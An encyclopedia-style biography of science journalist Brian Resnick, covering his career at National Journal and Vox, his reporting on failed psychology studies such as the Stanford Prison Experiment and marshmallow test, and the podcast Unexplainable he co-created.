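# Brian Resnick: science journalist, Vox editor and co-creator of the podcast Unexplainable

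## Career from student newspaper to science editor

Brian Resnick is an American science journalist. He covered psychology, space and medicine for the news site Vox and later became its science and health editor. He and the host Noam Hassenfeld also created *Unexplainable*, a Vox podcast about unanswered scientific questions.

Much of Resnick's reporting deals with results that turned out to be wrong and with how researchers behave once they find out. In *When Scientists Get It Wrong*, a segment of the American radio programme Science Friday, he explained why people so often think they are right when they are wrong. A related interest in what nobody yet understands led him to write and edit pieces on artificial intelligence. According to *Brian Resnick*, an October 2017 speaker's biography from ScienceWriters, he has tried to work out how scientific findings can help people think about the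 news.

### Delaware, The Atlantic and National Journal

Resnick graduated cum laude in psychology from the University of Delaware in 2011. As a student he was a managing editor of the campus newspaper, The Review, and won the E.A. Nickerson award for excellence in journalism, according to *Brian Resnick*, his author page on Nextgov, a site about technology in government. He studied psychology just before its researchers started to doubt large parts of it, which has some bearing on his later work. Around 2011 they began to discover that many published findings in the field do not replicate, meaning that the result does not appear again when someone repeats the study.

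He spent the following year as a fellow at The Atlantic, writing and editing for its website. His early work also appeared in Popular Mechanics and in The News Journal, Delaware's main daily newspaper.

After The Atlantic, Resnick spent about three years at National Journal, a Washington publication on politics and policy, as home page editor, online features reporter and staff correspondent. His Vox staff biography, *Brian Resnick*, also credits him with two cover stories for National Journal's weekly print magazine, which has since closed, but does not give their titles.

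Much of Resnick's work at National Journal was quick political news. He wrote, often with a colleague, about the argument over the Iran nuclear deal, President Obama's remarks after the 2015 shooting in Charleston, and John Boehner's resignation as Speaker of the House that autumn. These articles are archived under *Brian Resnick* at Government Executive, a site for federal managers that carried National Journal articles.

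Resnick's science stories often had a political angle. In 2013 he wrote that sixteen minutes was the best tornado warning anyone could give at the time, and that Congress wanted to change that. He also reported on a bill to establish a national park on the moon, and in 2014 on a newly discovered dwarf planet that astronomers were calling "Biden" until it had a proper name. A 2013 article on drug-resistant bacteria, whose headline didn't mention politics, was a question-and-answer interview with a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, about infections that had killed 23,000 people in a year.

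Resnick also drew on psychology in his political coverage at National Journal. In 2013 he wrote about research in which college students made more rational decisions than intelligence agents. In 2015 he reported a study that found women better than men at listening to political opponents, and asked whether Hillary Clinton's famous name was helping her in early polls, since people are drawn to familiar names. That summer he wrote about the advantages of narcissism in a campaign, using Donald Trump as the example, and about software that could tell Republicans from Democrats by the way they talk. In each case he applied a research finding to something in the news, an aim he later stated at Vox.

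Resnick was still writing about politics, including press conferences and terrorism arrests, in the same months as the psychology pieces. The Nextgov and Government Executive archives cannot show how he divided his time, because editors there picked the pieces that suited their readers.

### Vox and explanatory journalism

Ezra Klein, Melissa Bell and Matthew Yglesias launched Vox in April 2014. The site became known for explanatory journalism, which covers the background and causes of a news event as well as the event itself. James Murdoch's company, Lupa Systems, has owned Vox since May 2026.

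Klein announced the project in January 2014 in *Vox is our next*. He argued that journalists had become better than ever at telling people what was happening but were still not nearly good enough at giving them the context to understand it. He blamed habits that news organisations had carried over from print. A printed newspaper has limited room, so its editors fill it with whatever has changed since yesterday and trust readers to remember the rest. A web page has room for the rest, but Klein thought that online journalists had gone on treating newness as a virtue when it had only ever been a "painful compromise".

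Vox first tried to remedy this with the "card stack", a set of bright yellow cards that defined terms and gave background. For instance, a card on "insurance exchange" could accompany any article about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The card's writer kept it up to date, so nobody had to explain the term again in each article.

Explanatory journalism is much older than Vox. In November 1984 the Pulitzer Prize board announced a separate prize for it, partly because the judges had not known where to put a 29,000-word account in The Seattle Times of how Boeing developed the 757 airliner. Mother Jones had been publishing and updating explainers online since 2011, as *A site that meets all your news needs* (2014) pointed out in the Columbia Journalism Review a month after Vox launched. *Swati Sharma is leading a new era in Vox's mission* (2021), from Nieman Lab at Harvard's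 journalism foundation, therefore goes too far in crediting Vox with having pioneered the form. The Columbia Journalism Review article found the novelty in Vox's public ambition to be a user's guide to the news. Vox says in its *About Us* that it popularised the genre, which is easier to defend.

Anyone who explains why something happened has to choose among causes, and two careful reporters may choose differently. Readers new to the subject are unlikely to notice the choice. Critics of Vox raised this problem early on, including a columnist at The Week who called the site's output partisan commentary disguised as questions and answers. Vox accepts that journalists have biases, and promises to be clear about its views and show its work so that readers can form their own opinions. How well this works in politics is debatable. Pointing to the studies behind an explanation can make this easier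 in science, but only if the studies are sound. Resnick spent much of his time at Vox covering unsound studies.

Vox's house style also suited a science reporter in another way. In a 2016 entry for the Online Journalism Awards, Vox listed five tenets, starting with "Never underestimate the reader's intelligence, nor overestimate her knowledge." Someone writing about particle physics or clinical trials for the general public has to explain every unfamiliar term without talking down to readers who can follow the argument.

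### Reporter at Vox

Resnick joined Vox between late September 2015, when National Journal's report of Boehner's resignation carried his name, and October 2017, when the ScienceWriters conference introduced him as a Vox journalist. He probably joined early in that period, since his year at The Atlantic and three years at National Journal would have ended in 2015 if he started right after graduating in 2011.

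By October 2017, according to the ScienceWriters conference, Resnick was writing daily stories and longer features on psychology, political science, space, public health, medicine and physics. That month he spoke in the conference's closing session about how science journalists cover natural disasters.

Resnick's title was still "science reporter" in June 2018, when the hosts of Everything Hertz introduced him in *Science journalism (with Brian Resnick)* (2018), an hour-long podcast interview. They asked him how he judges the quality of research and how to write a great headline. They also discussed whether psychiatrists or journalists should diagnose a president, what Resnick had changed his mind about, and science stories about questions to which no one knows the answer. *Unexplainable*, a series of such stories, began less than three years later.

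Resnick was promoted to senior reporter after that interview. Science Friday lists him as both senior science reporter and co-creator of *Unexplainable*, so he probably still had a reporter's title when the podcast launched in early 2021.

As a senior reporter, Resnick still covered a wide range of subjects, including the social and behavioural sciences, space, medicine, the environment and, according to Vox, anything that makes a person think "whoa that's cool". He wrote about what the human excrement left on the moon might mean for astrobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, whether what people see with their own eyes is "real", and structural problems in scientific institutions. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, he wrote about what to expect over the following years.

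### Editor and co-creator

Resnick later became science and health editor, in 2021 at the earliest if the title Science Friday used for him was current. By then, Klein and Yglesias had left Vox, in late 2020, and Swati Sharma, previously a managing editor at The Atlantic, had become editor-in-chief, in early 2021.

The new job was different from reporting. A reporter finds a subject, reads the studies, interviews people and writes the piece under their own byline. A story editor shapes the structure, claims and wording of a piece that someone else reported. The editor may ask whether a study really supports the reporter's sentence about it, or move an explanation up to where the reader first needs it. On many newspapers and sites, the person in charge of a subject also helps decide which stories get written.

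Editing can change a piece a great deal, but very little of it is visible afterwards. If an editor talks a reporter out of an exaggerated claim, readers never learn that the claim was there. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell what a particular editor contributed. The opinions in an edited piece still belong to the reporter or guest who expressed them, not to the editor.

Resnick co-created *Unexplainable* and was also its co-editor, which according to Vox meant "shaping the editorial direction of the series". He presented some stories himself, on subjects from dark matter to love. He is credited as co-creator for helping to devise the show, whether or not he worked on a given episode, so his role in any one episode can be confirmed only from that episode's credits.

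He also kept writing his own articles. His last ones for Vox include several guides to the total solar eclipse that crossed the United States in April 2024. For one guide, he and Joss Fong gathered accounts from eight eclipse chasers, people who travel to see eclipses. In another article, he mapped where billions of cicadas would emerge in spring. He also argued that scientists should take seriously the old and much-ridiculed hypothesis that the Earth is a living thing. In an essay on "the dress", the photograph that some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold, he described its spread as the moment when the internet's shared reality began to break down.

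### After Vox

By April 2025, Vox was describing Resnick as its former science and health editor. One of his eclipse guides includes consolation for readers who missed the eclipse of 8 April 2024, so he probably still worked at Vox then and left within the following year.

An undated entry for *Unexplainable* in the podcast database Podchaser lists Resnick as editorial manager at *Science* magazine, but it omits his job as an editor at Vox, and no stronger source confirms the *Science* position.

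*Unexplainable* has continued since Resnick left Vox. Moskowitz (2026), in *Why we love unexplainable mysteries*, interviewed Hassenfeld as its host for Scientific American in September 2026. By then, Netflix also carried the show as a video podcast. StationLM's *Brian Resnick*, a machine-generated index of podcast episodes, lists him as co-creator in a May 2026 episode, at least a year after he left the staff. It also credits him with co-reporting and producing a September 2025 episode about signs of life on Mars. He may therefore have done some work for the programme after leaving Vox, but podcasts often rerun or update old episodes, and an automated summary is weak evidence.

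## Reporting on how science gets things wrong

The replication crisis became one of Resnick's main subjects as a reporter at Vox. Psychologists use the term for a wave of failed replications that began around 2011 and included some findings taught in introductory courses. In June 2018 alone, Resnick published two articles and an interview about problems with famous studies.

Resnick noted in *Intellectual humility* (2019) that one large project retested 100 psychological experiments with more rigorous methods and got the original result in only about 40 percent of cases. This can happen without cheating. Suppose that twenty laboratories test an effect that does not exist. By the usual statistical standard, about one of them will appear to find it by chance. That laboratory has an exciting result to publish, while the other nineteen tend not to publish theirs, so journal readers see only the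 positive finding. Small samples make this worse. Researchers who use them often miss real effects, and a difference in a small group has to look large to meet the standard, so the published estimates tend to be too high.

### The Stanford Prison Experiment

In August 1971 Philip Zimbardo, a psychologist at Stanford University, set up a mock prison in the basement of the psychology building. He recruited 24 college-aged men, paid them $15 a day and randomly assigned half as guards and half as prisoners, as the sociologist Augustine Brannigan recounts in Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo’s Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?*. Police picked up the prisoners at their homes. Zimbardo played the prison director, and an undergraduate, David Jaffe, played the warden. Some guards humiliated the prisoners, several prisoners seemed to break down, and Zimbardo ended the study after six days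 instead of the planned two weeks.

He concluded that a situation can make ordinary people cruel or submissive. Random assignment was important to this claim. If chance decides who becomes a guard, the guards and prisoners should not differ in personality, so any difference in their behavior should come from the role. But the reasoning fails if the researchers also tell the guards how to behave.

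On 7 June 2018 the writer Ben Blum published an exposé of the Stanford Prison Experiment on Medium, based on unpublished recordings and interviews with participants. Resnick explained Blum's findings to a wider audience in *The Stanford Prison Experiment was massively influential*, published on 13 June, and connected them to the replication crisis.

The most damaging recording is of a conversation between Jaffe and a guard who had been hanging back. In *Transcript of Meeting between the Warden and Guard 7*, Jaffe tells him that "every Guard is going to be what we call a tough Guard". The guard replies that he is not too tough, and that he would do nothing and let things cool off if it were up to him. Jaffe says the researchers want to show the world what happens when guards behave in a certain way, and that for this "we have to have Guards who behave that way". Jaffe, one of the people running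 the experiment, was asking for the harshness that was supposed to be its result.

Resnick concluded that the findings of the Stanford Prison Experiment were "very wrong", and blamed deceit as well as poor method. His article's headline called the study a fraud. He still thought it could be taught as history, because Zimbardo and others of his generation were trying to understand why ordinary people had gone along with Nazism.

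Resnick interviewed Zimbardo for Vox on 28 June. According to Knowt's *Stanford Prison Experiment*, a set of anonymous study notes on the interview, Zimbardo accepted that the warden had pressed for toughness but said this concerned only one guard. Resnick asked whether others might have acted cruelly, without being told to, to please the researchers or to help science. Zimbardo thought most had not. He conceded that the study had no control group, and preferred to call it a demonstration. Resnick also asked for evidence from other experiments that behaviour comes from an interaction between character and situation, but Zimbardo could not think of a study.

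Zimbardo gave a longer written answer in *Statement from Philip Zimbardo*, where he named Resnick among his critics and cited a 1979 Australian prison simulation. The researchers who ran that simulation had concluded that hostility in prisons comes mainly from the regime, not from the personalities of inmates and officers. Zimbardo also argued that his own guards turned harsh only after the prisoners rebelled on the second day. He pointed out that some guards stayed decent throughout, and argued that the cruel ones must therefore have acted on their own initiative.

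That last argument also counts against Zimbardo, because if the cruel guards chose to be cruel, the situation explains less of their behaviour than he had claimed. His defence of the warden is also weak. He quotes the request for a "tough guard" and calls it mild by the standards of real prisons, but omits Jaffe's remark that the researchers needed guards who behaved that way. Brannigan writes that Zimbardo's assistant reprimanded several guards, not one, for being too soft. In November 2018, Zimbardo said in The Stanford Daily's *Unchaining the Stanford Prison Experiment* that the only reason to let a guard go was "if he was not playing his role".

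Zimbardo had a better case about the prisoners. Resnick had stated as fact that the study's most famous breakdown was an act. The prisoner, Doug Korpi, told Blum that he had been faking. But Korpi had earlier said in a documentary that the mock prison was the most upsetting experience of his life, and according to Zimbardo, he has changed his story several times. Resnick would have been safer attributing the claim to Korpi.

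Whether "fraud" was the right word is debatable. Zimbardo himself had put the recordings in Stanford's archive, which suggests he wasn't trying to hide them. But he had long said that the guards made up the prison's rules as they went along. The French social scientist Thibault Le Texier found almost identical rules in a term paper that Jaffe had written months earlier, about a mock prison he and two classmates had run in their dormitory. Zimbardo left that trial out of his accounts for decades, according to Retraction Watch. He therefore gave a false picture of where the guards' behaviour came from, whatever his intentions. Resnick's article now includes an update about a later critique in American Psychologist, with more evidence that the guards knew what results Zimbardo wanted.

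Resnick also used the article to revisit other classic experiments, drawing on investigations by the science journalist Gina Perry. In the Robbers Cave experiment of the 1950s, researchers manipulated boys at a summer camp into forming hostile groups. Perry found that they had tried it before, failed, and never mentioned the failure in an academic paper. She also found signs that staff in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments had departed from their script and may have coerced participants into giving what seemed to be electric shocks. Resnick did not dismiss Milgram's conclusion, and he reported a more recent study in which many people again found an authority's demands a compelling reason to give shocks. But he warned that failed attempts to repeat Milgram's work might be unpublished.

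The prison study is still famous, and Perry (2025), in *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, asked why it is so influential. Brannigan, writing after Zimbardo's death in October 2024, thought the study could not be formally retracted because the journal that published the first peer-reviewed paper on it closed in 1978. He hoped instead for more responsible textbooks, which Resnick had also asked for.

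### The marshmallow test

A week before the prison article, on 6 June 2018, Resnick covered the marshmallow test. The original researchers had been fairly careful, but other people had made too much of their results. In the test, which the psychologist Walter Mischel developed at Stanford, a researcher offers a young child one treat now or two for waiting 15 minutes. Mischel and his colleagues later found that children who had waited longer tended to get higher scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, and to have fewer behavioural problems. Some schools started teaching children to delay gratification.

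The evidence for this was thin. Many of the children had parents who taught or studied at Stanford, and the SAT analysis used only 94 scores, all reported by parents, according to the parenting site The Artful Parent. In 2018 Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan retested the idea using existing data on 918 children (a figure also from The Artful Parent). They focused on children whose mothers had not attended college. Their test differed from Mischel's in that the longest possible wait was seven minutes.

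In *The "Marshmallow Test" Said Patience Was Key To Success*, Resnick reported on a replication of the test. Children who waited longer at age four still did better at fifteen, but the correlation was half the size of the original. It almost vanished when the researchers compared children with similar family backgrounds and intelligence. They found no link with later behaviour, even without controlling for these factors. Most of the test's predictive power came from whether a child could wait 20 seconds, which makes it hard to believe that the test measures a sophisticated form of self-control.

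Mischel told Resnick that he welcomed the new paper, but that the controls were bound to shrink the correlation. Intelligence and a stable home are part of what helps a child to wait, so controlling for them also removes some of what the test picks up. This is a fair defence of the test as a predictor of how children will do, but it does not help schools that want to improve children's prospects by teaching them to wait. Watts said in the Association for Psychological Science's *A New Approach to the Marshmallow Test Yields Complicated Findings* that teaching this skill without changing broader abilities would probably have very small effects later on.

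Some people thought the backlash had gone too far. Collins (2018), in *The marshmallow test held up OK*, complained that critics on Twitter had reacted too quickly. Resnick mostly avoided this mistake in his article. He wrote that the new study did not completely reverse the old one, and noted that Mischel's team had warned in 1990 that their correlation might shrink in a larger sample. He was less careful seven months later, when he listed the test among textbook findings that were "bending or breaking".

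### Why people miss their own mistakes

Zimbardo's refusal to change his mind seems to have stayed with Resnick. In his 4 January 2019 essay on intellectual humility, Resnick quoted a famous psychologist who had angrily told him, "I will stand by that conclusion for the rest of my life". He did not name the psychologist, but the quotation links to the Zimbardo interview.

Resnick used the psychologist Mark Leary's definition of intellectual humility as the recognition that what one believes may be wrong. An intellectually humble person can still be confident and need not give in to every challenge. After several months of talking to scholars about it, Resnick thought that people lack intellectual humility because they cannot see their own errors and are afraid to admit the ones they do see.

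To illustrate the blindness, he used an audio clip that had spread online in 2018. Some people heard "Laurel" and others heard "Yanny", and both groups were sure they were right. The brain has to guess at what is making a sound, but the guess comes so easily that it feels like a fact. The psychologist Chris Chabris told Resnick that people "confuse effortlessness with accuracy". A repeated lie seems truer for a similar reason, because it is easier to process the second or third time. Resnick also cited David Dunning, who studied how people with little skill at a task tend to overestimate how well they do it. Dunning complained that readers always apply this finding to somebody else.

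Resnick discussed the fear of admitting mistakes with Will Gervais, a psychologist who had co-authored a 2012 paper in the journal *Science*. In one experiment, people reported weaker religious beliefs after looking at a picture of Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker*. The sample was tiny, and another laboratory found no effect when it repeated the experiment with a much larger one. Gervais knew that the original data were weak, but he still worried about his career and what people would think of his other work.

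Resnick told readers that such fears are mostly unfounded. He cited studies by the social psychologist Adam Fetterman, in which people who admitted being wrong came across as friendlier and almost never as less competent. But scientists also have to worry about their careers. Resnick himself writes that researchers get ahead by publishing as many positive findings as possible, and someone who withdraws a finding has one fewer. This is in tension with his assurance that admitting a mistake is safe.

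He proposed institutional remedies. Scientists can preregister a study, committing to a design before they start so that they cannot easily change the plan later and pick out the results they like. They can also publish their data for others to reanalyse. And they need places to admit mistakes without being punished, such as the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which the personality psychologist Julia Rohrer had started with colleagues. It invited researchers to say publicly that they no longer believed one of their own findings.

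The project had produced six statements when Resnick wrote about it. Rohrer told him that she had received a lot of positive feedback but "just a handful of statements". The final paper contained thirteen. So few statements from such a large field suggest that researchers find it much easier to approve of them than to write one, although some may have had no findings they doubted.

Resnick returned to the subject with Rohrer on Science Friday, where another guest, the psychologist Julia Strand, described the risks of admitting a mistake. Strand had discovered that a striking result of hers came from a timing error. People seemed to respond very fast in one condition of her experiment because she had accidentally given it a head start. She told Science Friday that she cried when she realised this. She would have to tell her students, her co-authors and the dean, and her tenure committee was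 meeting that month to decide whether she would keep her job. She did admit the error, and this evidently did not end her career, since the programme introduces her as an associate professor at Carleton College. However, someone who lost a job this way would be less likely to be heard on the radio.

Resnick himself raised one objection to his essay: much of the research linking humility to open-mindedness relies on questionnaires, and people may not know how humble they are or may not answer honestly. He replied candidly that he would treat the value of humility as a personal conviction, and invited readers to convince him otherwise, but this does not strengthen the psychological claims.

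### Does reporting on error feed distrust?

Someone who reads many articles about failed studies may decide that scientists are not worth listening to. Resnick would not want that, and he also criticised Donald Trump for claiming a "natural instinct for science" while dodging a question about climate change.

His most direct reply is in the prison article, in a passage about teaching. A 2016 study in the journal Current Psychology examined how 24 introductory textbooks handled 12 contested ideas or myths, and found a good deal of biased coverage. The researchers suspected that textbook writers were overselling psychology to attract students, and Resnick admitted that this might have worked on him as an undergraduate. He argued that textbooks undersell the subject when they leave out the replication crisis, because students who learn about it also learn that scientists try to correct their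 errors.

This argument works well in a classroom, where a teacher has a whole term to explain how researchers have improved their methods, but less well for someone who only sees a headline with the word "fraud." The prison experiment is also a poor example of science correcting itself. Psychologists and prison researchers had always doubted it, but it was a writer on Medium who made the field address those doubts, almost 47 years later. The marshmallow test is a better example, although the data for a new study had existed since the 1990s before anyone used them to re-examine it.

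In the humility essay, Resnick added that some beliefs, such as that the world is round, need no humility. He did not explain how a reader without training can tell a settled question from an open one, a problem that most people who distrust science struggle with. He also did not cite any research on whether news of failed replications makes people trust scientists less.

### How Resnick chose and judged studies

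Resnick discussed his methods on Everything Hertz on 18 June 2018, five days after the prison article appeared. The hosts spent about three minutes on the quality of research and more than ten on headlines. They also asked whether scientists should worry that journalists will misrepresent them, and how scientists can best pitch their work to a reporter.

His articles from that month show more clearly how he judged studies. In the marshmallow article he considered the number of children, their family backgrounds, and whether the researchers had run an experiment or only found a correlation. He quoted researchers from both the old and the new studies, and the psychologist who had edited the new paper. In the prison article he told readers that psychologists used to publish experiments on about 50 undergraduates and now aim for hundreds. He applied similar standards to evidence for his own argument,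 warning that the textbook study's choice of 12 topics was arbitrary and that the books dated from 2012.

Resnick mostly chose studies that readers had already heard of. This made his articles interesting, but famous studies are a poor sample of psychology as a whole. They often became famous because their results were surprising, and surprising results are more likely to be wrong. Resnick also criticized his own profession, writing that journalists had given small studies more importance than they deserved.

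### Covid-19 and reinfection

The pandemic presented a different problem, because in 2020 there were no long-term studies of Covid-19 to check. That year, Resnick looked at whether people could catch the disease twice. He and Eliza Barclay reported, in an article that the Genetic Literacy Project excerpted, that a 25-year-old man in Nevada had joined "a handful of other confirmed cases" of reinfection in people without immune disorders.

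The true number of reinfections was almost certainly higher, because scientists generally had to compare the virus's genes from both illnesses to confirm one, and few patients had samples from each. Reinfection later became common, especially after the Omicron variant spread in late 2021, although an earlier infection still gave many people some protection against severe illness. Resnick and Barclay were right to take the early cases seriously, but no one could have predicted from a handful of patients how common reinfection would become.

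## Unexplainable and the reporting of unanswered questions

In 2020, Resnick reported on Covid-19 while scientists did not know how long immunity to it would last. That autumn, Vox tried out a podcast he had helped devise about unanswered scientific questions.

### From pilot to weekly show

The pilot aired on 24 November 2020 as an episode of *Today, Explained*, Vox's daily news podcast. The daily podcast's host, Sean Rameswaram, said his team had never had so much feedback about anything, according to *With ‘Unexplainable’ Vox Media tests spinning off podcast episodes into standalone, evergreen shows*, an article in the media and marketing trade publication Digiday. Vox said the pilot was one of the quarter's five best-performing episodes but would not give Digiday audience figures.

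*Unexplainable* launched as a weekly series on 10 March 2021. According to Digiday, the first episode was about how smell works and the second was about a failed journey to the centre of the Earth. Resnick's episode on dark matter must have come out at about the same time, because it appears between the trailer and the smell episode in the podcast's feed. Another early episode, "Is a ton of psychology just ... wrong?", returned to his old subject.

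Hassenfeld, who had been a reporter and producer on *Today, Explained*, became the new show's host and producer, and also writes music for it. Resnick came from Vox's science coverage. In *Vox Unexplainable on Beatie, Brian & Bob*, an episode script from April 2026, Hassenfeld credits the reporter Byrd Pinkerton as a co-creator alongside Resnick and himself. Rameswaram also helped. As creative director of Vox Audio, he worked on bringing the style of *Today, Explained* to new projects, according to *Sean Rameswaram*, a biography from the New York public radio station WNYC.

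The credits do not separate the three creators' ideas, though Resnick had been discussing such questions since at least his Everything Hertz interview.

Vox also had commercial reasons for wanting a show that did not depend on the news. Some advertisers avoid news and politics, and an advertising executive told Digiday that the market for science podcasts was far from saturated. Vox could sell a sponsor both time in an episode and space beside related science articles. An episode about dark matter also goes out of date more slowly than one about a vote in Congress, so Vox can run it again years later.

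### What counts as an unanswered question

Hassenfeld told Digiday that the show was about science questions rather than answers, the reverse of Vox's usual explainer. It covers questions that researchers are working on but have not answered, which excludes most of what any one person doesn't know. A reporter who wonders why the sky is blue, for example, can look it up, because physicists worked it out in the nineteenth century. But although scientists know that molecules in the air bind to receptors in the nose, they still have trouble predicting from a molecule's structure what it will smell like. A reporter who calls all the experts on smell will hear competing theories.

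The show's questions also differ from paranormal mysteries, although the subjects can look similar. An early episode of *Unexplainable* covered ball lightning, which witnesses have described for centuries as a glowing sphere that drifts through the air. Physicists have proposed mechanisms for it and tried to produce it in laboratories.

In a February 2024 episode, Resnick discussed the search for extraterrestrial intelligence with the science journalist Robin George Andrews. According to a machine-written summary on Shortform, a site that condenses books and podcasts, they contrasted astronomers' methods with unsupported claims about UFOs. Someone who has already decided that a light in the sky was a spacecraft has nothing left to test, whereas astronomers who search for radio signals can decide beforehand what would count as a detection and check whether a signal came from a human transmitter.

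Even real scientific questions differ in what it would take to answer them. Resnick wrote a companion list for Vox of 17 mysteries that researchers cannot yet solve, including what the universe is made of, where dogs came from and how we should define death. A detector might one day show what the universe is made of, while tracing the origin of dogs depends on which bones and DNA have survived. More data may never settle how to define death, because two doctors can agree about everything happening in a body and still disagree about whether to call it dead.

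Podcast Business Journal's launch notice, *NEW: Unexplainable* (2021), sets out the plan for an episode. Hassenfeld would introduce an unanswered question, explain why it matters, describe what people are doing to answer it, and consider how an answer might change our understanding of the world. The last step is riskier than describing the research, because the presenters have to go beyond the evidence and imagine a result that nobody has.

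### An episode on life on Mars

Resnick and the producer Mandy Nguyen followed this plan in an episode that Unexplainable reran on 22 September 2025 as *Did we find signs of life on Mars?*, with a new introduction by Hassenfeld. The original narration describes NASA's Perseverance rover as having been on Mars for more than a year. The rover landed in February 2021, so the original episode probably dates from 2022.

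The closing credits confirm that Resnick and Nguyen reported and produced the episode, but the work was about three years old, so they don't show that he did anything for the show after leaving Vox. Although Resnick was also a co-editor of the series, Catherine Wells edited this episode, with additional edits from Hassenfeld and the producer Meradith Hoddinott.

Hassenfeld's introduction is about a rock that Perseverance found in the summer of 2024 in Jezero Crater, the site of an ancient lake. The rock was red, with small white spots that had dark rims. On Earth, marks like these typically have a biological origin. The rover also detected organic compounds and two minerals that microbes can produce. Katie Stack Morgan, the mission's project scientist, had her team vote with their eyes closed on whether this was a potential biosignature, or trace of life, and she saw many hands go up. Hassenfeld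 tells listeners that the same minerals can form without life and that, according to a new peer-reviewed paper, a biological origin was plausible but not proven.

The original episode starts with how the question of life on Mars has changed. About a century ago, many people assumed that Mars had inhabitants, and the astronomer Percival Lowell thought they had built canals. In 1965 the Mariner 4 spacecraft flew past and photographed a cratered desert. Later missions found signs of ancient rivers and lakes, so scientists began to ask whether anything had lived there billions of years ago.

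Resnick and Nguyen's case for looking begins with spacecraft photographs of what seems to be the remains of a huge river delta, which suggests that a lot of water flowed there over a long period. All known life needs water, so microbes could have lived in it, and sediment could have buried them and then turned to rock. Lindsay Hays, a NASA astrobiologist whom Resnick interviewed, points out that life would also have had to last long enough to spread, and that its traces would have to survive somewhere people can find them. The presenters have evidence only for the water, though the other steps give scientists a reason to search, and they openly call it "a real long shot".

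As a caution, they also describe a meteorite from Mars that researchers collected in Antarctica in 1984. When scientists later cut it open, they saw tiny worm-like shapes, which some thought were fossil bacteria. Many scientists now think water reacting with rock made the shapes. Morgan Cable, who works on a rover instrument that maps the elements in a rock by firing X-rays at it, explains that this is why researchers do not rely on a single image or chemical test. They want to bring samples back to Earth, where laboratories have equipment that would not fit on a rover.

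In the last part of the episode, Resnick and Nguyen discuss what a discovery would mean. Almost all of this is conjecture, as they make clear with many ifs and maybes. If Martian microbes shared an ancestor with life on Earth, life must have travelled between the planets, perhaps on a piece of rock that an asteroid knocked loose. It might even have started on Mars. If the two were unrelated, life would have begun at least twice around the same star, which would suggest that it is common elsewhere. The presenters don't mention that scientists would need to learn a good deal about how the microbes worked to tell these two cases apart, and that rocks more than three billion years old may hold only faint chemical traces.

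A few rocks without signs of life would reveal little about the rest of Mars, so one of the presenters exaggerates in saying that every answer would shift our perspective. When Resnick asked Hays what she would do if the samples contained nothing, she said she would want to look somewhere else on the planet.

The rerun kept the original narration, in which NASA and the European Space Agency will collect the samples some time after 2030. By September 2025 the White House had proposed cancelling that mission, but Hassenfeld does not mention the proposal in the introduction.

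### Dark matter in print

Vox planned to publish many episodes as articles too. For one of the first, Resnick wrote *Dark matter holds our universe together. No one knows what it is*, a long companion piece that starts with the best evidence and ends with the least certain ideas.

He begins with the astronomer Vera Rubin, who in the late 1960s worked with her colleague Kent Ford to measure how fast stars move in the Andromeda galaxy. In the solar system, planets farther from the Sun move more slowly, with Mercury traveling at about 106,000 miles per hour and Neptune at about 12,000. Newton's laws give the speed *v* of an object in a circular orbit at distance *r* as roughly √(*GM*/*r*), where *M* is the mass inside the orbit and *G* is a constant. Neptune is about 78 times as far from the Sun as Mercury, so it should move slower by a factor of √78, or a little under nine, and it does.

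Rubin and Ford expected the outer stars of Andromeda to lag in the same way, but those stars moved as fast as the ones further in. If *v* stays the same as *r* grows, then *M* must grow in proportion to *r*. So a great deal of mass had to lie far from the centre, where astronomers could see very little. Resnick takes care to tell readers that Rubin wasn't the first to notice fast stars at the edge of a galaxy. She became famous for checking the result in 20 galaxies, then 40, then 60.

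The article then adds other evidence for dark matter. Light bends as it passes through regions with a lot of unseen mass. When clusters of galaxies collide, much of the ordinary matter slows down while the dark matter seems to carry on unaffected. Dark matter also helps physicists explain how galaxies formed. The astrophysicist Katie Mack compares all this to inferring the wind from bending trees, rustling leaves and a floating plastic bag. Each might have another cause, but wind explains all three.

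Resnick is much less definite about what dark matter is. He calls a new kind of particle the scientists' "best guess" and adds that no detector has found one. He also reports the rival view that dark matter does not exist and that physicists have misunderstood gravity. The Yale physicist Priya Natarajan calls this "a definite possibility" but says nobody has a theory of gravity that accounts for all the observations. Towards the end, Resnick describes a "dark sector", a hidden universe with its own variety of components, which he labels as speculation.

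He could have presented the rival view more fully. He does not quote any physicist who holds it, although he quoted researchers from both the old and new studies in his marshmallow article. He uses the colliding clusters only to show that dark matter passes through things. They are also among the best arguments against explaining dark matter away with a new theory of gravity, because most of the gravitational pull ends up in a different place from most of the ordinary matter. Including this would have helped readers understand why most physicists favour dark matter.

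### Whether mysteries make science look weak

Resnick's dark matter article addresses the worry that a weekly show about what scientists do not know could leave listeners thinking that scientists know very little. He recalls that early in the pandemic people craved answers about immunity that scientists could not yet give, and argues that this "didn't mean the scientific process was broken". He also says that Rubin's discovery did not show that everything known about matter was wrong. Physicists had been right about ordinary matter, but there was also about five times as much dark matter.

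This helpful distinction also fits the Mars episode. The meteorite made scientists stricter about what counts as a sign of life, but it did not make them doubt that Mars once had rivers. In both stories, listeners hear what is well established before what is still unknown.

Resnick is less careful when he lists other mysteries in passing. He writes that scientists do not really understand how bicycles stay upright. They have had equations for a bicycle's motion since 1899, and modern versions correctly predict the speeds at which a riderless bicycle will balance itself. They still lack a simple rule for which designs will do this, but his wording makes that fairly narrow gap sound like ignorance of something basic.

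He also overgeneralizes from dark matter when he writes that whatever we know is "insignificant compared to what we have not yet explained". He supports this with a good joke by Rubin, that the ratio of dark to visible matter in a spiral galaxy, about ten to one, is probably also the ratio of our ignorance to our knowledge. But a galaxy's mass doesn't measure how much there is to know about it. His claim may well be true, but no one could test it.

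### The show in 2026

Lupa Systems (2026) announced on 8 July that it had completed its purchase of Vox and the podcast network. The next day, Variety's *Netflix Inks Exclusive Deal for Video Episodes of Vox Media Podcasts ‘Unexplainable’* (2026) reported that Netflix had bought exclusive rights to video versions of *Unexplainable* and the music podcast *Switched on Pop*.

Netflix has since listed 20 episodes. Some are about traditional scientific puzzles, such as why people are ticklish. Others are conversations with writers, including one with the science communicator Hank Green about why he takes pseudoscience seriously. Another episode is about whether you should lean your seat back on a plane, which is mostly a question of manners rather than one researchers could settle. The show's subject is now broader than the launch notice described.

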